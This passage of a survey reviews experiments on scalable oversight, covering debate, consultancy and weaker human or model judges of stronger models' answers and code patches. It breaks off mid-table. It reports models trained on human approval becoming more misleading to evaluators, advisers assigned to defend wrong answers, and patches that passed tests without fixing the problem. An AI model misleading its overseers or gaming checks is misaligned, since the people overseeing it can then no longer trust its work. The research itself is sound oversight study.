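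McAleese and colleagues conclude that language models had already passed the point where typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. They cite the models' performance on PhD-level science questions, which is evidence of how well models solve problems rather than how well people judge the answers. Their own experiments with code are better evidence, at least for contractors like those in the study. Training models on such people's approval can make their output harder to evaluate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators made more errors in judging a model's answers after it had been trained this way.

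### Judges who could not program

OpenAI's contractors were programmers, so they lacked only some of the model's skill. In 2024, researchers at New York University tested a much wider gap in skill between overseer and model, close to Cotra's proposal that people who can't program should supervise a model that can. They recruited five people with no programming experience, all of whom had worked on Khan's debate experiments, and asked them to settle disputes about what programs do.

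Each judge saw a short function, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to decide which one the function would produce. GPT-4 had made up the wrong output and tried to make it plausible. Before deciding, the judge heard either a debate or a consultancy, and could use a search engine.

An invented example shows why such a question is hard for a non-programmer. In Python, sorted(["10", "9", "2"]) puts the three items in the order 10, 2, 9, where a non-programmer would probably expect 2, 9, 10. The quotation marks mean that the items are text, so Python sorts them by their first character, as a dictionary would. The judge can see everything the model is given, but needs someone to explain the rule and a reason to believe the explanation.

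Each of the two pilots had its own four questions and ran 10 debates and 10 consultancies on them. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued about functions from HumanEval, a collection of fairly simple programming exercises. The second used much harder questions, of the kind employers set in job interviews, and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus.

The researchers then dropped the project in that form, mainly because the models argued poorly for wrong answers. On the easy questions, they couldn't make a convincing case for a false output. Whatever instructions the researchers tried, the arguments for right and wrong answers also differed visibly in style or formatting, which could give a judge clues unrelated to the code.

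Another difficulty was that Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at lying. The researchers removed every such hint and tried to strengthen the false arguments in another way. They gave the honest side a step-by-step record of what the program did, and gave the dishonest side a version that a separate copy of Claude had altered to support the wrong output. This helped only a little, and the models kept making obvious mistakes.

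On the harder questions, the models defending the correct output also made too many mistakes. A judge can't find the truth by working out which debater is honest if both are confused. Debaters have to understand the subject, and in 2024 these models didn't understand the harder programs reliably enough.

Judges did well in the consultancies, and the researchers took this as a sign that the test was invalid. If judges accepted 90% of a consultant's correct answers and rejected 90% of the false ones, they would be right 90% of the time without any debate, and debate could add at most 10 percentage points. More importantly, the experiment was supposed to imitate a future in which a model knows far more than its overseers and can exploit that. If judges can detect the model's lies without understanding the code, the experiment has not recreated that danger. The researchers therefore did not count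 the pilots as evidence against debate.

The judges made little use of the search engine, visiting fewer than one website per dispute on average. They may not have known what to look for. If so, asking both models what search would settle the dispute might have helped.

Even with better liars, pilots of this size could have detected only a huge effect. If judges were right 75% of the time in both arrangements, the standard error of the difference between 10 debates and 10 consultancies would be

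√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 10) = 0.19

or 19 percentage points, and using only four questions makes the result less certain still. Other researchers have avoided the cost of recruiting people by having weaker models judge disputes about code.

The judges in the pilots were less skilled than the models and had no information hidden from them, so the expertise gap was real. But a valid test of oversight also needs a model that can use its advantage to mislead and is right often enough to be worth consulting, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus met neither requirement.

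### What expert maintainers still caught

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source program, are much closer to the best available reviewers than OpenAI's contractors were. They know the software well and have to deal with any problems in the code they approve. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers reviewed code by models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

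The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, and automated tests check whether it solved the problem. METR recruited maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and used the 95 problems from those projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests.

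METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the same projects had previously accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR used 68%, not 100%, as the standard for models.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the models' passing patches the maintainers would have accepted. Five models attempted 95 problems each, which makes 475 attempts, and the maintainers' approval rate was 34.9 points lower than the pass rate on the tests:

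passed the tests: 265 / 475 = 55.8%

approved by maintainers: 55.8 − 34.9 = 20.9%

share of passing patches approved: 20.9 / 55.8 = 37%

relative to human patches: 37 / 68 = 55%

Even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness, a little under half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to adopt.

The maintainers objected to three kinds of fault. Some patches passed the tests but did not properly fix the problem. Some fixed it but broke another part of the program. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of faults changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the remaining faults concerned only code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved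 on those too. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 problems. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the problems, so in this sample the tests were far more likely to pass a bad patch than to reject a good one.

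METR is cautious about drawing conclusions about the models' abilities, because each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and maintainers may well find fewer faults in patches from the models of late 2026.

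The study shows that in 2025 expert reviewers still caught important faults that automated tests missed. It doesn't show how many faults the maintainers missed, because nobody checked the patches they approved. METR also didn't have a model review the same patches, so the results don't establish whether the maintainers were still better reviewers than the best models. The 2024 date for models outperforming human reviewers therefore applies only to paid contractors and short programs.

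## Weaker models as judges: experiments that hide nothing

The pilots with non-programmers covered only 40 disputes. Larger experiments with people are slow and expensive because researchers have to design a procedure that people can follow, revise it after trials, and pay participants to spend tens of minutes on each question. In 2022 Samuel Bowman, first author on the Anthropic sandwiching experiment, suggested testing ideas faster by replacing the non-expert with a weaker language model. In one of his examples, a small model judges a debate between two more capable models about exam questions.

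When two models see the same material, the capability gap between them is real, but the experimenter decides how large it is by choosing the models. Experimenters could have found such a pair even when no model could outperform a careful person, so these experiments can't show when models overtook people. They can test whether help that works for an overseer who can't see a text also works for one who is less capable.

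The weaker model also needs a reason not to copy the stronger one's answers. Researchers have given it one by instructing advisers to defend wrong answers, by relying on the stronger model's mistakes, or by choosing questions on which two advisers disagree.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Every question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small Google model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

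In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. One task used stories from QuALITY, as Khan and colleagues had done, and another used Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA questions, with a specialist's explanation of the correct answer as the article. In the others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These six tasks covered MMLU, GPQA without the explanations, school mathematics, logic exercises, questions that invite common misconceptions, and college-level questions with images.

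Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every type of task. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article on tasks that had one. The last column covers the five text tasks with nothing hidden.

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
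| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse than alone |

On the questions with images, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, debate made no clear difference either.

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no disadvantage to overcome when nothing was hidden. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are better stand-ins for an overseer weaker than the models it judges, and Kenton and colleagues conclude from their results that debate gave a small benefit or none. Even GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence, because if debate had no effect on any of the four judges, at least one of four independent comparisons would still reach p = 0.037 about 14% of the time (1 − 0.963⁴ = 0.14).

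Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less impressive than it sounds, because a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time can make a judge worse. Suppose a judge alone gets 70% of two-choice questions right, and a consultant talks it into the assigned answer on half of them, whether that answer is right or wrong. The judge's accuracy falls to 50% on those questions and stays at 70% on the others:

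consultancy: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60%

If the two sides' arguments in a debate cancelled each other out, the judge's accuracy would stay at 70%. Debate would then beat consultancy by 10 points even though the judge had learned nothing from it.

### What the hidden article contributed

These results suggest that the hidden-story experiments mostly measured how well debate passes on missing information. When Kenton and colleagues hid the article, debate helped three of the four judges, but all four did best when they could read it. When the judges already had all the information, most of debate's benefit disappeared. Kenton and colleagues also point out that in Khan's experiment, quotations alone helped the model judge more than quotations with arguments.

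On GPQA, an honest debater who had a specialist's explanation could quote the step that settled the question. When the debater had no such explanation, the judge had to follow the chemistry. The hidden-text results are still useful evidence about overseers who lack time or access, such as someone who can't read every file a model has used, but they are much weaker evidence about overseers who lack knowledge.

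These debates may understate what the method could do. Developers train chat models to answer questions, and probably much less to judge arguments, so the judge has had more practice at answering alone than at judging a debate. Developers also train models to be honest, which may have weakened the arguments for wrong answers. And the full method requires training debaters to win debates, which nobody had done here.

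Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people normally use a model. When the adviser argued alone, judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On the tasks with nothing hidden, overall accuracy was about the same with or without an opponent. For training, though, catching more wrong answers may be worth rejecting more right ones, since a judge who approves wrong answers rewards the model for its mistakes.

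To find out why debates failed, the researchers read 24 in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve concerned logic exercises, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the objection. The other 12 debates concerned common misconceptions, and six of them failed because the question was ambiguous.

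### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a judge uses an objection. In their version of debate, one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the discussion, and decides whether the solution is correct.

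The comparison is a consultancy with the same proposer and no critic. The proposer always defends its own solution, so its wrong answers are genuine mistakes, and forced lies no longer lower the consultancy score.

The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell must be right. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts against hidden tests for the programs and known solutions to the puzzles.

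Accuracy is a poor measure here. On the logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 72 of 119, or 60.5%, so a judge who approved everything would be 60.5% accurate. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For each of these two groups, they calculate

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts in the group / (2 × correct verdicts in the group + all wrong verdicts)

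and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A perfect judge scores 1. The judge who approves everything scores 144 / (144 + 47) = 0.75 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.38.

### One pairing worked through

Opus 4.6's judge was the older Claude Opus 4.5, which solved only 28.8% of the puzzles by itself. The published error rates correspond to the following counts.

| Who judged, and what it saw | Right answers accepted, of 72 | Wrong answers rejected, of 47 | Macro-F1 |
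|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, with the answer only | 47 | 28 | 0.62 |
| Judge, in a consultancy | 69 | 14 | 0.62 |
| Judge, in a debate | 71 | 25 | 0.77 |
| Critic | 70 | 23 | 0.74 |

In the consultancy, the judge made 3 + 33 = 36 wrong verdicts:

right answers: 2 × 69 / (2 × 69 + 36) = 0.79

wrong answers: 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 36) = 0.44

macro-F1: (0.79 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.62

In the debate, it made 1 + 22 = 23:

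right answers: 2 × 71 / (2 × 71 + 23) = 0.86

wrong answers: 2 × 25 / (2 × 25 + 23) = 0.68

macro-F1: (0.86 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.77

The gain is 15.7 points before rounding, counting 0.01 as one point. Most of it comes from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. It approved 33 of the 47 wrong answers when it heard only the proposer's defence, and 22 when it also heard a critic.

However, debate did not catch more wrong answers than a judge that saw the answer without any discussion. That judge rejected 28 wrong answers, three more than in the debate, but it also rejected 25 right ones. Opus 4.5 couldn't solve most of the puzzles, so it often worked out a slightly wrong rule and rejected a correct grid. With the discussion, the judge accepted nearly all of those right answers. But it still approved almost half of the wrong answers even with the critic's help, which is a problem for a developer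 who mainly wants to avoid rewarding mistakes.

### Why a gap in solving is not enough

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In the table, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the judge's when the judge sees only the answer, estimated from the published error rates. The last two columns show the judge's gain from the critic's opening statement over seeing only the answer, and its gain from a full debate over a consultancy. All three figures are in points of macro-F1.

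| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone | Critic's lead | Gain from critic's opening | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 12 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 16 | 17.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 19 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | −6 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
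| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 1 | 2.3 | −0.2 |

The code pairings show that being better at solving problems doesn't make a model a useful critic. Debate helped the judge a great deal when it was paired with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than the judge, but made no clear difference with gpt-oss-120B, which solved 8.7 points more than its own judge. Debate didn't help in the pairing of Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B either, even though the gap was larger, at 13.2 points.

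A critic only has to tell whether a given solution is right, not solve the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge was already better at this than its critic, so the critic's opinion couldn't help it. The common observation that models check answers better than they produce them doesn't explain the results either, because this was true of the stronger model in all five pairings.

Elasky and colleagues therefore propose that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of trusting it.

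### Checking or copying

The scores alone are weak evidence for the second condition. A judge that copied the critic's verdicts would have the critic's macro-F1, so its gain would equal the critic's lead. In the three successful pairings, the gain from the critic's opening was within about two points of that lead. We would expect this result whether the judge copied the critic or checked the criticism and usually reached the same conclusion.

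To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning and record how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done its own checking, for example by tracing the program or working out the rule. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 78% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. These differences are large, but no human had checked Claude's labels.

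Two programming problems show the difference. In one that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe as a success, a program had to arrange n points in a tree, a branching structure with a single root. Each point has a size, which counts the point itself and everything below it, and the sizes had to add up to a given total. The smallest possible total comes from attaching every other point directly to the root:

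n + (n − 1) × 1 = 2n − 1

For three points the minimum total is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples in the problem, found no mistake and approved the program. The critic then pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked it out itself, tried three points with a total of 3, and rejected the program without needing the ability to write a correct one.

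In the other case, the right output for an input of 0 was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic warned that 0 would fail, although it misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

Critics also invented faults, wrongly rejecting a correct solution in 3% to 11% of programming problems but in less than 2% of logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge who doesn't run the program, while the examples in a logic puzzle quickly expose an invented rule.

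### How far five pairings go

The two conditions are a hypothesis that fits five cases. Even if the critic's lead had nothing to do with the benefit of debate, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three successful pairings had the three largest leads. The researchers also considered other explanations, such as the judge's general ability, and considering more explanations makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the results can't show whether one alone would be enough. Both logic pairings succeeded, so something about the puzzles may have helped.

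The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the chosen judge. In one test, the researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself:

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |

The stronger judge benefited less from the same debates, so an experimenter who wants debate to look useful can choose a weaker judge. When the researchers removed several warnings to be sceptical from the judge's instructions, the smaller judge did better in the consultancy and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pairing, which puts the three successful gains between about 7 and 16 points.

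The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because it used more computation. On the programming problems, they gave the judge a second consultant with its own solution, which made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B worse. In the successful pairings, removing everything after the critic's opening statement left at least 94% of verdicts unchanged, and Kenton and colleagues had likewise found three rounds of argument no better than one. One independent check of the answer seems to provide most of debate's benefit, at least for models not trained to debate.

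### Advisers who settle their own disagreement

When a judge is too weak to check a criticism, the advisers can instead try to resolve the dispute between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, pairing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, as advisers. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

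The questions came from GPQA; SuperGPQA, a broader graduate-level collection; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions on more than 100 subjects. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the advisers disagreed and exactly one of them was right. In the debate, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the advisers looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn. This discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. The judge then read the discussion and answered the question.

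| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one of the two advisers was right on each question, so picking between their answers at random would score 50%. Always siding with the more accurate adviser would score 64.6%, higher than the judges scored with any of the methods. The judges didn't know which adviser was more accurate, but a developer could find out from a small set of questions with known answers.

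The averages combine two pairs with very different results. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, collaboration scored 67.6%, slightly better than Kimi's 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, well below Claude's 64.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude began with the right answer to 63.6% of the contested questions, but the judges were right on only about 38% after the discussion, apparently because Claude had given up many correct answers.

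The judges had very little effect on the results. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two advisers agreed on the right answer. When they agreed on a wrong one, the judge almost never rejected it. This method is a reasonable way to get better answers from honest models, and Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the advisers are generally reliable. But it offers little protection against advisers that try to mislead the judge or that share a mistake.

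The best method also depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points for stronger ones. Like the results from Elasky and colleagues, this suggests that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a debate between two experts.

### What model judges cannot show about people

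A person and a weak model may both fail to solve a problem but differ in how well they judge an argument about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker models. We therefore can't assume that results from one kind of judge apply to the other.

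Model judges and human judges probably miss different mistakes. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and the stronger model came from the same developer and may have learned similar habits. In about nine in ten or more of the cases where judges approved a wrong solution to a logic puzzle, they had accepted the proposer's rule and checked only the examples the proposer had worked through. People can make the same mistake, but these experiments don't show how often they would, or whether a critic would lead them to correct it.

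Model judges' reactions to instructions can also be hard to predict. Removing the sceptical warnings improved the smaller Qwen judge's results in the consultancy but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every arrangement. Neither result is strong evidence of how a human reviewer would respond to the same warnings. People also get tired, have limited time, and may stop checking after a long run of correct answers, and these experiments reproduced none of this.

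A model judge can agree closely with people's average ratings and still differ from them in other ways. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of how well models handle executives' decisions, a model judge's scores correlated strongly with human scores. But the judge overrated the best systems, underrated the worst, and missed much of the variety in people's opinions.

Bowman himself still prioritized experiments with people. Kenton and colleagues also call for studies with human judges. They say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow the arguments of models far more capable than themselves.

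## People judging the models of 2025 and 2026

Experiments with people take so long that the models in them are often out of date when the results appear. One study with human judges published in 2025 used models from 2023, and another used GPT-4o, from 2024. Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study used a more current model, with debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. As models become more accurate, researchers also have to ask whether the overseer would do better to accept the model's answer without checking it, which mattered less in the earliest experiments.

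### Accepting the model's answer

In open consultancy, unlike ordinary consultancy, the model gives the answer it would choose itself. Elasky and colleagues used a version of this with model judges. If the model is right 75% of the time, anyone who accepts all its answers scores 75%. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should check whether an oversight method beats that score.

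The team, led by the company Modulo Research, recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered each question alone, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. Before the conversation, half of them also read arguments that a model had written for both answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

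People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answers. Those who had read arguments for both sides scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. The arguments helped people catch the model's wrong answers, but the overall difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

A short calculation shows why this baseline is hard to beat. Let m be the share of questions the model gets right, r the share of its right answers that the overseer rejects, and c the share of its wrong answers that she catches. With two choices, rejecting a wrong answer means picking the right one, so

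accuracy = m × (1 − r) + (1 − m) × c

The 192 participants each faced one wrong answer, and 72 of them caught it, so c was 37.5%. Their overall score then implies that they rejected about 18% of the right answers:

0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.71

The overseer beats the model only if the errors she catches outnumber the right answers she spoils, which means

c / r > m / (1 − m)

These participants were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. That would have been enough to improve on a model that was right 60% of the time, but for a model that was right 75% of the time, they needed to be three times as likely. The required ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and 24 at 96%. As a model improves, people can therefore go from improving its answers to making them worse, even if they remain just as good at spotting mistakes.

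The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people had caught a mistake. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, previous knowledge, or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question GPT-3.5, but it will work less well on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

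### Why the teams of 2022 beat their model

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people with an assistant scored well above the assistant alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the Modulo study, reanalyzes the conversations from that experiment. On MMLU, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. They did best on questions where they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest.

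The scores fit this explanation surprisingly well. The average participant alone scored 57.2%, which corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers and guessing the others. If such a person accepts the answer of an assistant that is also right 57.2% of the time on everything she doesn't know, she scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

and the real teams scored 75.4%. Such a close match is partly luck, since the assistant probably did worse on the questions that people found hard. People may also have sent more messages because a question was difficult, so the message counts don't prove that questioning the assistant was useless.

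But if the explanation is right, the advantage of working with a person shrinks as models improve. On the same assumptions, the team's lead over the model is the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the share the model gets wrong. In 2022 that was 0.43 × 0.428, or 18 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it would be 2 points.

This strategy wouldn't have helped with the timed reading task, where nobody knew the stories beforehand. The reanalysis found no link between conversation length and outcome on that task.

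### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom $17.50 per question to work through 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and gave a final probability for each answer.

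Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One problem asked which of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better. The translations differed only in one word, klaku or krixa. GPT-4 translated these as "cry" and "scream" and chose the version with klaku. Its top suggestion was to look up klaku.

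Participants scored 73% with the suggested questions and 74% without them, a difference chance could easily explain. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time because the researchers had again chosen questions to produce that rate. Participants each did about 16 hours of research and scored no better than they would have by accepting every answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Specialists thought that only 39% of the suggested questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

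Payment may also have affected the results. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the suggested questions did slightly but significantly worse than those without. The researchers then changed the instructions and offered later participants $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared. But the later group had only 39 people, so a small difference would have been hard to detect.

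Unusually, Recchia and colleagues also measured how well people did without the model. Ten more participants researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73%. The real capability gap was therefore about 2 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, so there may have been no gap. The measured gap in the experiment with GPT-3.5 was 20 points, but those people had answered immediately from memory. Web access and 20 minutes may have been enough to close most of that gap, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different people and questions.

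Two of the ten unaided researchers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of scores was 12 points without GPT-4's answers and 4 to 6 points with them. Reading the answer first seems to have pulled both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own score, although ten people are too few to be sure.

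Recchia and colleagues note that they tested only simple methods and that their results show little about oversight in general. They also knew of no published test in which human judges used an oversight method to beat open consultancy with a frontier model.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way for people to improve on an AI that outperformed them. The researchers trained an AI fact-checker to search the web for evidence and judge whether single sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. 475 people from Prolific did the same task with their own searches.

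On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%. A majority vote of several people's ratings was right 80.6% of the time. Both the AI and the people could search the web, so this directly measures a gap on the task itself. But people spent less than two and a half minutes per sentence on average, and might have done better with more time. The answer key also came from more careful human raters, so the result shows only that the AI was better than ordinary raters.

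The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between the runs as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human majority. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, which raised the overall score by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

to 89.3%. The gain is small but statistically significant. It is probably a little flattering, because the researchers picked the 62% threshold from the same results.

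Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. This fits what happened to Modulo's freelancers, who knew GPT-4's answer before they began their research. But as the raters gained practice, even the quotations stopped helping them, and the AI's verdicts made them less accurate.

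Jain and colleagues succeeded largely because they gave people the sentences where the baseline was low, since accepting the AI's verdict on them would have been right only 60.5% of the time. The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. About 125 of its roughly 236 errors were on sentences that the method never sent to a person.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps fact-checkers who begin with an opinion, as they often do. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that specialists had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. Of the 68 judges, 34 held mainstream views. The other 34 believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

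Judges first said whether a claim was true. They then heard three rounds of either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy, and could ask questions before giving a final verdict. The consultant argued for the truth about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before consultancy | After | Before debate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
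| Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate, mainly because GPT-4o talked them out of correct answers. In 76 sessions, the consultant argued against a mainstream judge's initially correct answer, and the judge ended up wrong in about 60% of them. Sceptical judges in the same position ended up wrong about 39% of the time.

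The comparison between debate and consultancy is less reliable than the improvement within the debates. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. By then, these judges had also had more practice. They started only about 2 points higher, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

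The experiment also doesn't establish that GPT-4o was better than its judges. GPT-4o could cite a collection of web sources, some reliable and some not, while the judges saw only what it mentioned, so part of its advantage was information they couldn't see. The main analysis compares judges with one another and leaves out how well GPT-4o could classify the claims by itself, so the capability gap is an assumption. When GPT-4o judged the debates, it scored 69.8%, almost the same as people. It reached 78.5% when the researchers instructed it to play a person with one participant's background and opinions and told the debaters about that person. It isn't clear why imitating people, half of them sceptics, would make a model more accurate than the people themselves.

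### Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5

Carro and colleagues also recorded people's beliefs before a debate, but chose subjects on which few people have strong opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion, artificial embryo models and "mirror" molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in the debates, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and one assigned side in the consultancies. The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy and could not consult outside sources.

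The votes in the table come from groups of three people who had seen the same debate. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing answers, so the members hadn't met as a group. In the weighted vote, answers from more confident judges counted for more.

| Method | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
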